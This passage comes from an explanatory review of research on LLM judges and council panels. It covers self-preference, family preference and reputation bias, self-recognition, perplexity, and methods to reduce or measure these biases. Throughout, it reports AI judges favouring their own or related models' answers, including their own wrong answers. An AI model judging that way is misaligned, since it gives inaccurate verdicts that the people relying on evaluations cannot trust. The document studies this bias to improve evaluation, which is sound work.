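The third round is closest to the default LLM Council, which hides names but doesn't shuffle the answers. In that round, the model whose answer always came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did under a random order. Because the same model always held that position, the figure may partly reflect how that model's answers read at the top of a list, but it is still a reason not to rely on blinding alone.

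A smaller pilot suggests that names matter more when a question has no clear answer, but the evidence is weak. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026), seven models scored answers by three models to 58 questions, half factual and half about politics or preferences. No model scored its own answers. Of the 18 pairings of judge and author, names had a significant effect in one on the factual questions and in two on the others. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result in each group.

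The largest effect in the pilot was a 7-point change in the scores GLM 5.1 gave Sarvam M on questions about the international dispute over computer chips. Across all 29 political and preference questions, the change was 2.7 points and no longer significant. The direction is also unclear, because the formula subtracts the score with names from the score without them. A positive result should therefore mean that the name lowered the score, but Pardasani and Singh interpret it as an increase.

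### Whether hiding names makes the verdicts more accurate

A change in scores when names are hidden doesn't show which scores are better, because a model's reputation can be accurate. Margalit and colleagues compared their panel's scores with known answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Scores from other models correlated with accuracy at 0.90, while the models' scores for themselves correlated at only 0.54. This supports leaving out self-votes, but it isn't evidence about hiding names, because the judges saw no names in either case.

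Twenty-six payments experts in the merchant-risk study scored the same five texts without knowing which models had written them. On average, the LLM judges scored the texts 0.46 points higher than the experts with names and 0.43 higher without, and the panel ranked the texts in the same order as the experts both times. The experts put Claude's text 0.83 points ahead of Grok's, while the LLM judges put it 0.82 ahead with names and 0.57 ahead without. With only five texts and such uncertain scores, the closer match with names could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the names made the judges less accurate.

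## Whether judges recognise an author from the text alone

In the medical study, judges ranked their own answers more than one place higher than the other judges ranked them, even though the answers had no names attached. The judges may have recognised their own answers, but other explanations are possible.

Suppose a model, Ash, ranks its own unnamed answer above an equally good one by another model, Elm. Ash may have recognised its answer and favoured it for that reason. It may instead rate familiar wording highly, whoever wrote it. Or it may apply the same beliefs and standards when it judges as when it writes. For example, if Ash treats a scan as the right first test for a patient, it will recommend the scan in its own answer and mark Elm down for recommending a blood test first.

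These explanations predict different results when researchers change the text.

| Change | Recognition | Familiar wording | Shared beliefs and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a few words in Ash's answer | Preference weakens | Preference weakens | Little change |
| Show Ash a text by Elm that is just as familiar | Ash still prefers its own | No preference | Depends on the content |
| Rewrite Elm's answer in Ash's style | Preference weakens | Preference weakens | Preference remains |

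More than one explanation can be true of the same judge.

### The case for recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, first tested whether self-recognition leads to self-preference. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person and asked, in separate prompts, which summary it had written and which was better.

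GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time without special training. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further on pairs of summaries of 500 articles, with the correct author marked. Both models then recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Their self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, even on the collection they hadn't trained on.

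Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. As a check, they fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and these models fell on the same line. That supports a general link, but some of the control models would have fallen near the line anyway. For example, a model trained always to answer "1" scores 50% on both measures when its results are averaged over the two orders.

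The fine-tuning has another weakness. It trained the models to pick their own summary from a pair, and the quality test used the same kind of pair and reply. The models may simply have kept picking their own summary when the question changed to quality.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence, because its judges did a different task from the one they were trained on. After training on pairs of chatbot answers, they ranked several models' answers to 805 instructions, much as a council member does. GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places after the training, and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45.

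The researchers also trained each model to claim another model's text as its own. GPT-OSS 20B, trained to claim Qwen's text, ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher than before. Qwen, trained to claim the text of the larger GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. Both judges' preferences shifted toward the text they had learned to claim, as the recognition account predicts. A third model, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't fit the pattern and ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training.

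These experiments show that training a judge to claim a text as its own can make it favour that text, but not that ordinary judges favour their own answers for this reason. That would also require ordinary judges to be able to recognise their own text.

### Claiming the better answer

Untrained judges often say that whichever answer they consider better is their own. St. Amand and colleagues tested models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code, asking them which answer was theirs and which was better. When the models compared pairs, how often they preferred their own text explained 61% to 89% of the variation in how often they recognised it, depending on the kind of text.

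The tendency to pick the better answer as its own makes a strong model look good at recognising itself. If Ash usually writes better answers than Elm and both models do this, Ash will usually be right and Elm usually wrong, even if neither can recognise its own style.

St. Amand and colleagues therefore estimated how well each judge would recognise its own answer when the other answer came from a model with the same rating on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). When both answers appeared in a single message, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 judges, and clearly above it for 17 of them. They conclude that most judges have some real ability to recognise their own text.

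What looks like self-recognition may instead be self-preference. Equal Arena ratings mean that people like two models about equally, but a judge may still prefer one. If Ash prefers its own style and claims whichever answer it prefers, it will pick its own more than half the time without recognising it. The study also didn't control for length, so some judges may have picked the longer answer.

### *Style, Not Self*: what judges use to identify code

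Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, compared judges against simple rules, such as "pick the longer answer", on the same material. DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to three sets of Python programming problems. Seven more models wrote solutions to one set, the 257 MBPP problems. Judges then did four tasks: pick their own solution from a pair, say whether a single solution was theirs, say which of two solutions a named model had written, and choose the better of two unnamed solutions.

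In the pairwise task, a judge's success depended largely on whether its own solution was longer. Across 14 combinations of judge and opponent, the correlation between the two was 0.93. The table shows six of them.

| Judge | Other author | Judge's own solution is longer | Judge picks its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% |
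| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% |

Claude Haiku seems to recognise its own solutions well against DeepSeek's and very badly against GPT-5's, but in both cases it tended to pick the longer solution as its own. GPT-5 relied more on docstrings, the short descriptions at the start of a function. When only one solution had a docstring in its pairs with Grok, GPT-5 picked that one as its own 85.4% of the time. Always picking the longer solution would have been right in 97.5% of those pairs, compared with 81.9% for GPT-5.

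When judges saw only one solution, recognition almost disappeared. Barkhordar and Thapa measured recognition by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a judge claims its own code and how often it rejects other models' code. Guessing gives 50%. The 15 results, one for each judge on each problem set, ranged from 49% to 58%, and only two, both for Grok, remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

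Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading here. GPT-5 never identified a solution as its own in 1,668 attempts. Because two thirds of the solutions came from other models, always answering "no" gives an accuracy of 66.7% without showing any ability to recognise authorship.

#### Naming another model, and the prompt error

Reputation bias can return in a council if a judge recognises the work of another, well-regarded model. Barkhordar and Thapa tested whether a judge could recognise other models by telling it the names of both authors and asking which solution one of them had written.

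The first version of the prompt revealed which model wrote each solution. It named the two models and said the order was random, but the program shuffled the names along with the solutions, so the first name always belonged to the model that wrote Solution A. Eight of the ten runs with this error scored between 86% and 99%. The other two scored 19.9% and 31.0%, as one would expect if those judges had matched the names to the solutions in reverse.

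Eight of the ten runs compared Claude Haiku with DeepSeek. When the names were listed in an independent random order, the best judge on that pair identified Claude's code 81.6% of the time and DeepSeek's 69.0%. The rule based on length scored 89.0%. Barkhordar and Thapa excluded the faulty runs from their results, but the same error could easily occur in a council. If the prompt lists the council's members in the same order as their answers, removing the names above the answers does not hide who wrote them.

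Some judges could tell two styles apart but attributed them to the wrong models. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to find Claude Opus 4.6's code next to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's, it was right only 7.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Opus rarely wrote docstrings in this test, while Claude Haiku wrote them in 98% of its solutions. The judge may have associated docstrings with Claude in general, or it may have attributed the more polished code to the model it rated more highly. Reputation can affect a verdict even when the judge misidentifies the author, so in a council, Gemini's work could benefit from Claude's reputation.

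In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex did better than all the simple rules, distinguishing Gemini 2.5 Flash from GPT-5 with 76.2% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for the best rule. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5 come from the same developer, which may help it recognise GPT-5's style.

#### Blind preference for a model's own code

In the fourth task, judges chose the better of two solutions without being told who wrote them. Their instructions were to put correctness first and to ignore comments, docstrings and formatting unless these affected correctness. A third model judged the same pairs to show what an outsider would prefer. Only Claude Haiku clearly favoured its own code, and only against DeepSeek's.

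| Judge | Chooses Claude Haiku's original code | Chooses Claude Haiku's code after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, as outsider | 63.4% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 43.5% |

On the original code, Claude chose its own solution 11.8 percentage points more often than Gemini did. Much of this seems to come from a preference for documented code. When only one solution had a docstring, Claude picked it 84% of the time, despite the instruction. It also favoured documented code when neither solution was its own, in comparisons of Gemini with DeepSeek. When Claude compared its own code with Gemini's, which also has docstrings, it showed no preference for its own. If Claude had favoured its code because it recognised it, it should have done so there too, unless it can't tell its code from Gemini's.

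The normalised versions had no docstrings, comments or type hints (notes on the kind of data a function takes), and their local variables had neutral names such as "v0". They passed the same tests as the originals. Claude's preference disappeared on this code. Ten of the twelve recognition results that the researchers rechecked were now between 44% and 58%, close to guessing, whether they had been above or below 50% before. GPT-5.3-Codex's score for telling Gemini's code from GPT-5's fell from 76.2% to 57.8%, while DeepSeek's score for recognising its own code next to GPT-5's rose from 30.5% to 56.5%.

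The code still contained clues to its author, but the judges weren't using them. A simple statistical classifier, trained on the models' solutions, identified the author in 93% to 96% of the normalised pairs that included GPT-5 and in 58% to 83% of the others. Training could lead judges to use these clues, since a model can learn to recognise its own text from a few hundred examples.

The judges in this study are mostly small or fast models, and they judge functions of 7 to 20 lines. Council members are usually stronger, and their answers are often several paragraphs long, which leaves more room for a recognisable style. Panickssery and colleagues also found that their strongest model was the best at recognition. The study is therefore good evidence that models don't easily recognise their own short programs, but weaker evidence about long answers in ordinary prose.

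### Familiar text and perplexity

A judge may favour familiar text without making any guess about its author. Researchers measure familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds each next word easy to predict. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a text has N tokens and the model gives token i the probability p_i after reading everything before it, then

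perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if the probability is a quarter, the perplexity is 4. A model usually has low perplexity on its own writing because it wrote by choosing tokens to which it gave a high probability.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used this measure to test the familiarity explanation. They took pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared on Chatbot Arena, and had eight models judge them. For each judge, they first measured self-preference as

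P(judge agrees with people | people prefer the judge's answer) − P(judge agrees with people | people prefer the other answer)

GPT-4 had the highest value. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer, a difference of 0.52. Some of that gap may reflect the difficulty of the cases. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* raises this objection to such measures in general.

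Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the six open models they could test favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. At the same perplexity, those four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

But GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, wasn't among the six because its perplexities were unavailable. The results for oasst-pythia-12b also suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. That model favoured low-perplexity text more than people did and had lower perplexity on its own answers, yet its measured self-preference was slightly negative.

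*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text from related models is more familiar to a judge. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers, and no judge saw an answer it had written itself. Judges gave tokens in text from their own family an average probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for text from other families. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

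Judges also favoured text from their own model family. With quality and length controlled for, a shared family multiplied the odds of a favourable verdict by about 1.35. When the analysis also controlled for how predictable the judge found each answer, the multiplier fell to about 1.12, a 61% reduction in the effect on the log-odds scale.

Awuni and colleagues caution that this result does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Similar training could make two models write alike and also favour the same kinds of answer. Familiarity would then correlate with favourable verdicts even if it had no effect on them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary a text's predictability without changing its quality.

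### Disguising the judge's own answer

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, AAAI 2026) comes close to such an experiment. The researchers used multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles that averaged about 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave a reason. The judges then saw two such answers, one right and one wrong, in both orders, and the researchers kept only the verdicts that didn't change with the order.

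Mahbub and Feng call a judge's preference for its own answer harmful when that answer is the wrong one. When the judge's own answer was wrong, picking it as the better answer had a correlation of 0.63 with claiming it as its own. Mahbub and Feng take this as support for the recognition account, but the correlation would also appear if judges claimed whichever answer they preferred, as St. Amand and colleagues found they often do.

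#### Replacing two words

The researchers then had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms and left the competing answer unchanged. The table shows the results for four additional judges. "Correct verdicts" covers only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, while recognition covers all cases.

| Judge | Correct verdicts, before → after | Recognition of own answer, before → after |
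|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Replacing just two words with synonyms made every judge favour its own wrong answers less often. The edits didn't seem to make the answers worse. Thirty people compared the original and edited versions of 500 answers and found no difference in quality, and the same edits changed the judges' verdicts much less when another model had written the answer.

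Still, most of the bias remained. Mistral, Kimi and GPT-OSS continued to pick their own wrong answers about two thirds of the time. Recognition also doesn't easily explain Mistral's figures. It identified its own answer in only 8.3% of cases, yet before the edit it chose its own wrong answer 73% of the time. Inconsistent replies counted as failures, which may partly explain the low 8.3%, but there is still little sign that Mistral recognised its own answers.

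The experiment shows that wording affects the result, but familiarity could explain the improvement just as well as recognition. Replacing a word in the judge's answer with a synonym it would not have chosen makes the answer both less predictable and harder to recognise.

#### Why the bias came back

Wording does not seem to be the only cause of the bias. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competing answer so that both answers read like the judge's own work. The judges became more likely to claim their original answer as their own and more likely to favour it when it was wrong.

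A preference for familiar wording can't explain this, because the paraphrase should have made the competing answer more familiar and so more attractive. Recognition by style can't explain it either, since the paraphrase should have made the two answers harder to tell apart.

Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that the judge falls back on what it "believes". When the styles are alike, the main remaining difference between the answers is that one gives option B and the other option C. A judge that chose B when it answered the question will usually still rate B as correct, prefer the answer that gives B, and claim that answer as its own.

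The paraphrase may also have weakened the competing answer, because the judge was restating an argument for an option it had rejected. The human comparison tested only the synonyms, so it can't rule this out. But if this happened, the problem would still come from the judge's own views, which would have affected how it paraphrased.

Style still mattered for the stronger judges. In another test, the researchers swapped the reasons, so that each judge saw the competitor's correct option with a reason the judge itself had written. The three stronger judges became more likely to accept the correct option, while the two weaker ones became less accurate.

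The return of the bias limits what anonymity can achieve. Even if the author's identity were perfectly hidden, a judge could still favour answers that match its own conclusions. Zhou and colleagues would class this as partly error rather than bias. Removing the effect entirely would require verdicts that don't depend on what the judge considers true, which would make the judge useless. Hiding the author can't correct these mistakes, but a reliable answer key or a judge with different knowledge can.

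### Changing the judge instead of the text

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove self-preference by changing the judge's internal activity. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5, and a panel of three other models decided which summary was better. The researchers then looked for a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it runs to push its behaviour in one direction.

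The best vectors reversed 97% of the verdicts in which Llama had wrongly preferred its own summary, but they also reversed many correct verdicts. When the summaries had no authorship labels, one vector reversed 87% of Llama's correct votes for its own summary, and another reversed 47%. Reversing nearly every vote a judge casts for itself, right or wrong, is closer to banning self-votes than to making the judge fair. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models such as GPT or Claude don't have.

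### Rewriting answers before review

A council could instead rewrite every answer before the judges see it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also explores response style as a way to reduce self-preference. Rewriting can remove remarks such as "as a model trained by xAI", favourite phrases, and layout habits such as bullet points and bold headings. This would make recognition harder and weaken a preference for familiar wording. It might also reduce reputation bias, since a judge would have fewer clues about who wrote the answer. The content would stay the same, so any preference that comes from shared beliefs would remain.

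No experiment here tests rewording on a whole panel. Mahbub and Feng reworded only one answer in each pair, either the judge's own or the competing one, and they note that the effect of rewording both is unknown. In a council, every answer was written by one of the judges. The program could give each judge a different set in which only that judge's own answer is reworded, but each judge would then be comparing one reworded answer with three originals.

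Rewriting all the answers in the same way would be fairer, provided that the rewriter comes from outside the panel's model families, so that no panel member has the advantage of reading its own prose. If Ash rewrote the answers, they would all sound like Ash. Barkhordar and Thapa cite earlier research in which paraphrasing made authors harder to identify but left traces of the paraphraser's style.

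Rewriting the four answers would take a moderate amount of extra computing, adding four calls to the nine that the default LLM Council makes for each question.

The risk to accuracy is more serious. A rewriter can drop a qualification, turning "may cause bleeding" into "causes bleeding", or correct a mistake without saying so. The judges would then rank a text whose claims differ from the author's. With code, the program can run the same tests before and after the rewrite, as Barkhordar and Thapa did, but there is no equivalent test for a medical explanation.

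Even a small change can reduce accuracy when the judge was right to prefer its own answer. Mahbub and Feng measured the effect of the two synonyms on accuracy across all cases, including these. Six of nine judges became more accurate, but accuracy fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges with the strongest harmful self-preference. The edit made DeepSeek less likely to choose its own answer, including when that answer was correct.

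For some tasks, judges are supposed to assess style as well as content. A poem rewritten in neutral prose is no longer the same poem, and a letter of condolence can contain all the right information and still be badly written. Clear structure also improves an explanation, so a rewriter that gives every answer the same structure removes an advantage that a good author has earned. Removing docstrings made Claude Haiku's preference disappear, but many programmers would consider the documented code better.

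Rewriting therefore makes most sense for questions with short, checkable answers, where wording hardly matters. A council can test rewriting on a sample by having an outside judge rank the answers before and after. If the ranking changes a lot, the rewriting has probably altered more than style. When the only concern is that models vote for themselves, excluding self-votes takes less effort and works whatever the cause. Rewriting could still help with the remaining votes, where judges may favour a related model or one whose style they associate with a good reputation.

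## Self-preference and family preference in panels that are already blind

Excluding self-votes removes good judgements along with biased ones, because a judge that votes for its own answer may be right. To tell the two apart, researchers need a separate standard of quality, and the size of the bias they find depends on the standard they choose. Answer Rank Bias, the measure in the medical study, uses the other panel members' rankings. Other studies use judgements from people or outside models, or compare how the judge rates other authors' answers.

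### Human scores as the standard

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score all 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators scored the same answers on the same six criteria, such as completeness and helpfulness. The average human score, S, stands for an answer's quality in a regression that predicts the score from judge j:

score = α + δ_j + β_j·S + γ_j·own + λ_F·family + η_d + ε

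Here α is a constant, δ_j is the judge's general leniency, and β_j is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ_j measures self-preference. The variable "family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it, so λ_F measures family preference. The last two terms allow for differences between the criteria and for random noise.

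In a simplified example with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, people score two answers 0.5 each. The judge gives the other model's answer 0.4 and its own 0.65. If people instead scored the judge's answer 0.3 and the other 0.6, the judge would give them 0.49 and 0.48. These scores would look fair, even though the judge's self-preference had cancelled a large difference in quality.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models from their own families. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

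These estimates depend on the accuracy of the human scores. The annotators' average agreement was 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The measure can be misleadingly low when most answers get similar scores, and all three annotators agreed in 81% of cases. Still, annotators who score most answers alike can miss real differences in quality. The regression has no term for differences in quality between authors that the human scores miss. If GPT-4o gave its own answers credit for strengths the annotators missed, the regression would count that credit as self-preference, even if every other judge gave the same credit.

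The "own" term measures the bias that remains after blinding only if the judges saw no names. Otherwise, it would also include the effect of a visible name.

### Outside models as the standard

Human scores are expensive, so *Beyond the Surface*, a paper at the language-processing conference EMNLP, used "gold judgements" from other models instead. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which repeats that experiment, describes three gold judges: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of them was related to the models under test, and at least two had to agree on which answer was better. The bias is then

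bias = SP − Acc

where SP is how often the judge votes for its own answer and Acc is how often the gold judges prefer that answer. If Ash votes for itself 70% of the time and the gold judges prefer its answer 60% of the time, its bias is +10 percentage points. Any taste that Ash shares with the gold judges cancels out, whether or not people share it.

The same bias can be written as the difference between two kinds of mistake:

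bias = (1 − Acc)·W − Acc·(1 − R)

W is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and R is how often it does so when its answer is better. Suppose Ash's answer is better on 60 of 100 questions, and Ash votes for it on 54 of those. On the other 40, Ash wrongly votes for itself 16 times. Ash therefore gives itself 16 votes it should not have and withholds 6 it should have, a net gain of 10 votes over 100 questions, which is again +10 points.

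The formula also shows how a judge can seem biased merely because it judges badly. A judge that picks answers at random has W = R = 0.5. If it is a weak author whose answers the gold judges prefer 20% of the time, its measured bias is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +30 points, so it appears to favour its own answers. If it is a strong author whose answers they prefer 80% of the time, its measured bias is −30 points, so it appears to favour other models' answers.

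### The Evaluator Quality Baseline

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* addresses this by comparing a judge's wrong votes for itself with its wrong votes for other models. Suppose Ash's answer and Cedar's are both worse than Elm's. Ash first compares its own answer with Elm's, then Cedar's with Elm's. If Ash can't tell good answers from bad ones on this question, it should make the same mistake about as often for Cedar as for itself. For a question x, the difference is

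Δ(x) = s(x, own answer, reference) − s(x, other model's answer, reference)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer over the reference answer, here Elm's. The *Evaluator Quality Baseline* tests whether the average of Δ is above zero on questions where both answers are worse than the reference. A coin-flipping judge scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The study applied this test to 16 models and nine datasets, repeating four earlier lines of research, including the experiments by Panickssery and colleagues and by Mahbub and Feng. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments showed no self-preference or a negative one. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

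The starting point for that last figure was W, the rate at which a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. A judge that guesses would do this 50% of the time, so much of W was never evidence of a preference. The results for six sizes of Qwen 2.5 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, show how much this matters.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for other models' worse answers |
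|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

Self-preference shrinks as the models get larger if measured by the middle column, but grows if measured by the last. The smallest model was close to guessing. The largest made far fewer mistakes, but more than twice as many of them favoured itself as favoured another model. This is a single model line on one dataset, but council members are usually capable models, so it would be wrong to assume that the correction removes nine tenths of their self-preference.

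On the reading questions that Mahbub and Feng used, Qwen 2.5 7B voted for its own worse answer 30.0% of the time, 6.5 points less often than for other models' worse answers. Llama 4 Scout voted for its own worse answer 35.3% of the time, 6.5 points more often than for other models' worse answers.

The baseline matches answers by whether they lose to the reference, not by how wrong they are or why. If Ash and Cedar chose different wrong options on a multiple-choice question, Ash will favour the one it still judges correct, and the baseline will count this as self-preference even if Ash would have favoured any model that chose that option. The matching rule also allows a sibling model as the comparison, so if Ash's wrong answers are matched with Birch's, a preference for the whole family partly cancels out.

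### Equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested self-preference only on answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval questions, and two outside models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. A pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then judged pairs containing its own answer, with the two answers labelled only "Response A" and "Response B", so any self-preference arose without model names.

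The measure of bias is

β = ρ − ρ_null

where ρ is how often the judge picks its own answer in both orders. For ρ_null, the judge compares two other models' answers, one of which the researchers have designated as the target, and the rate is how often it picks the target in both orders. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, at 0.741 − 0.434 = +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative value, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229.

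Seven of the 20 models failed a basic test, picking the better of two clearly unequal answers less than 80% of the time. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers, four disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. Popov also found that a Claude model marked down unnamed texts from its own family. In the medical study, however, every Claude model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

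Subtracting ρ_null can't remove general preferences for style and length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. When Ash judges Cedar's answer against Elm's, either answer can be the target, so a consistent verdict counts as a win for the target in exactly one of the two cases. On average, ρ_null is therefore half the rate of consistent verdicts, whatever Ash prefers. If Ash always writes the longest answer and always picks the longest answer, then ρ is 1, ρ_null is 0.5, and β is +0.5, even if Ash has no special preference for itself.

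The equal-quality pairs are also less equal than they appear. The two outside models' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, about twice the threshold for calling two answers equal. Averaging the scores reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. In a test on cases chosen to be difficult, three human experts agreed with the method's division into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time.

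Some of the results are also inconsistent with each other. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B has an overall bias of 0.124, but at least 0.336 on each of three task types that make up 86% of the questions. The remaining questions could hardly pull the average down that far. Blind judges do seem to differ in both the size and direction of their bias, but the precise figures don't deserve much weight.

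### Family preference when no judge scores itself

Judges on a panel that excludes self-votes can still favour models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues isolated this family preference using two model sizes from each of four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts on 194 prompts.

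An obvious way to measure family preference is to ask whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than it supports the others. This is misleading, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers. Awuni and colleagues show the problem by breaking down P(j, c), the average support that judge family j gives to author family c:

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average, a_j is the effect of the judge, b_c is the effect of the quality of the author's answers, and γ_jc is the effect of the combination of judge and author. Comparing Qwen's answers with other answers under the same judge gives (4/3)(b + γ), which mixes quality with preference. Comparing the Qwen judge with other judges on the same Qwen answers gives (4/3)γ, which has no quality term. Answer Rank Bias uses the same logic for individual models.

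| Author family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Family preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points |

The Llama figures differ slightly because of rounding. Under the misleading comparison, Qwen appeared to favour itself by 16.0 points and Yi appeared to have no preference. Yi's judge gave its own family more support than the other judges did, about half compared with 42.1%, but a share of about half looks neutral on its own.

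The average family preference was 6.7 points, and 6.6 in a repeat with the four smaller judges at higher numerical precision. The effect didn't shrink when the analysis included verdicts from two human annotators on a subset of the pairs. But its size depended on the panel, and leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the average to 3.7 points.

Position bias probably hides part of the effect. In 55.4% of the pairs, changing the order changed the winner. The analysis gave each side half a vote in these pairs, so they can't show family preference. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average effect was 21.1 points, although that subset contains more verdicts from some judges than others and may not be representative.

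Awuni and colleagues say they hid the authors' names from the human annotators, but they don't print the prompt for the LLM judges. If that prompt named the authors, the names could have caused some of the preference. The medical study also found signs of a family effect, and its judges saw no names.

### A panel without measurable family preference

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, looked for the same bias and found no sign of it. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested 12 AI reviewing systems to see how many they could find. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each review had identified each planted error.

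Eight of the reviewing systems used models from a single family. For each system s, the researchers calculated

Δ_s = r_same − (r_1 + r_2)/2

where r_same is the share of planted errors that the judge from the system's own family counted as found, and r_1 and r_2 are the shares for the other two judges. Family preference would make this positive. The average was −1.37 points for astrophysics, with a 95% interval from −2.41 to −0.39, and −0.17 for machine learning, with an interval from −0.97 to +0.66. Adjusting for how generous each judge was in general made little difference.

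The judges' disagreements also show no sign of family preference. When only one judge credited a review, that judge would be from the reviewer's family about a third of the time if judges had no family preference and were equally likely to be the only one giving credit. The actual share was 16.9% in astrophysics and 24.3% in machine learning. One of the 16 adjusted results for individual systems was clearly positive, at +2.45 points for a Gemini reviewer, but with so many comparisons this may be chance.

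The most likely reason for the difference from the other studies is that these judges had an answer key. They received the review and a record of each planted error, and only had to decide whether the review mentioned it. All three agreed in 93.5% of cases, so a preference that affects only doubtful verdicts could have changed few of them.

The judges agreed much less when Zubeldia and colleagues asked a similar panel to decide whether criticisms of the unaltered papers were justified, a task with no answer key. The correlations between judges fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.32–0.58. This task is much closer to ordinary council work than the first, but the researchers ran the family test only on the first.

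The judges were also newer than those in the study by Awuni and colleagues, and they gave yes-or-no verdicts instead of choosing between two answers. The use of newer models alone can't explain the difference, because the medical study found strong preferences among models released in 2026. To confirm that the answer key is responsible, a study would have to give the same judges the same texts with and without the key.

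Even when a question has a correct answer, judges who don't know it may favour their own wrong one, as they often did with Mahbub and Feng's reading questions. Councils usually answer questions without an answer key, so the reassuring result probably doesn't apply to them.

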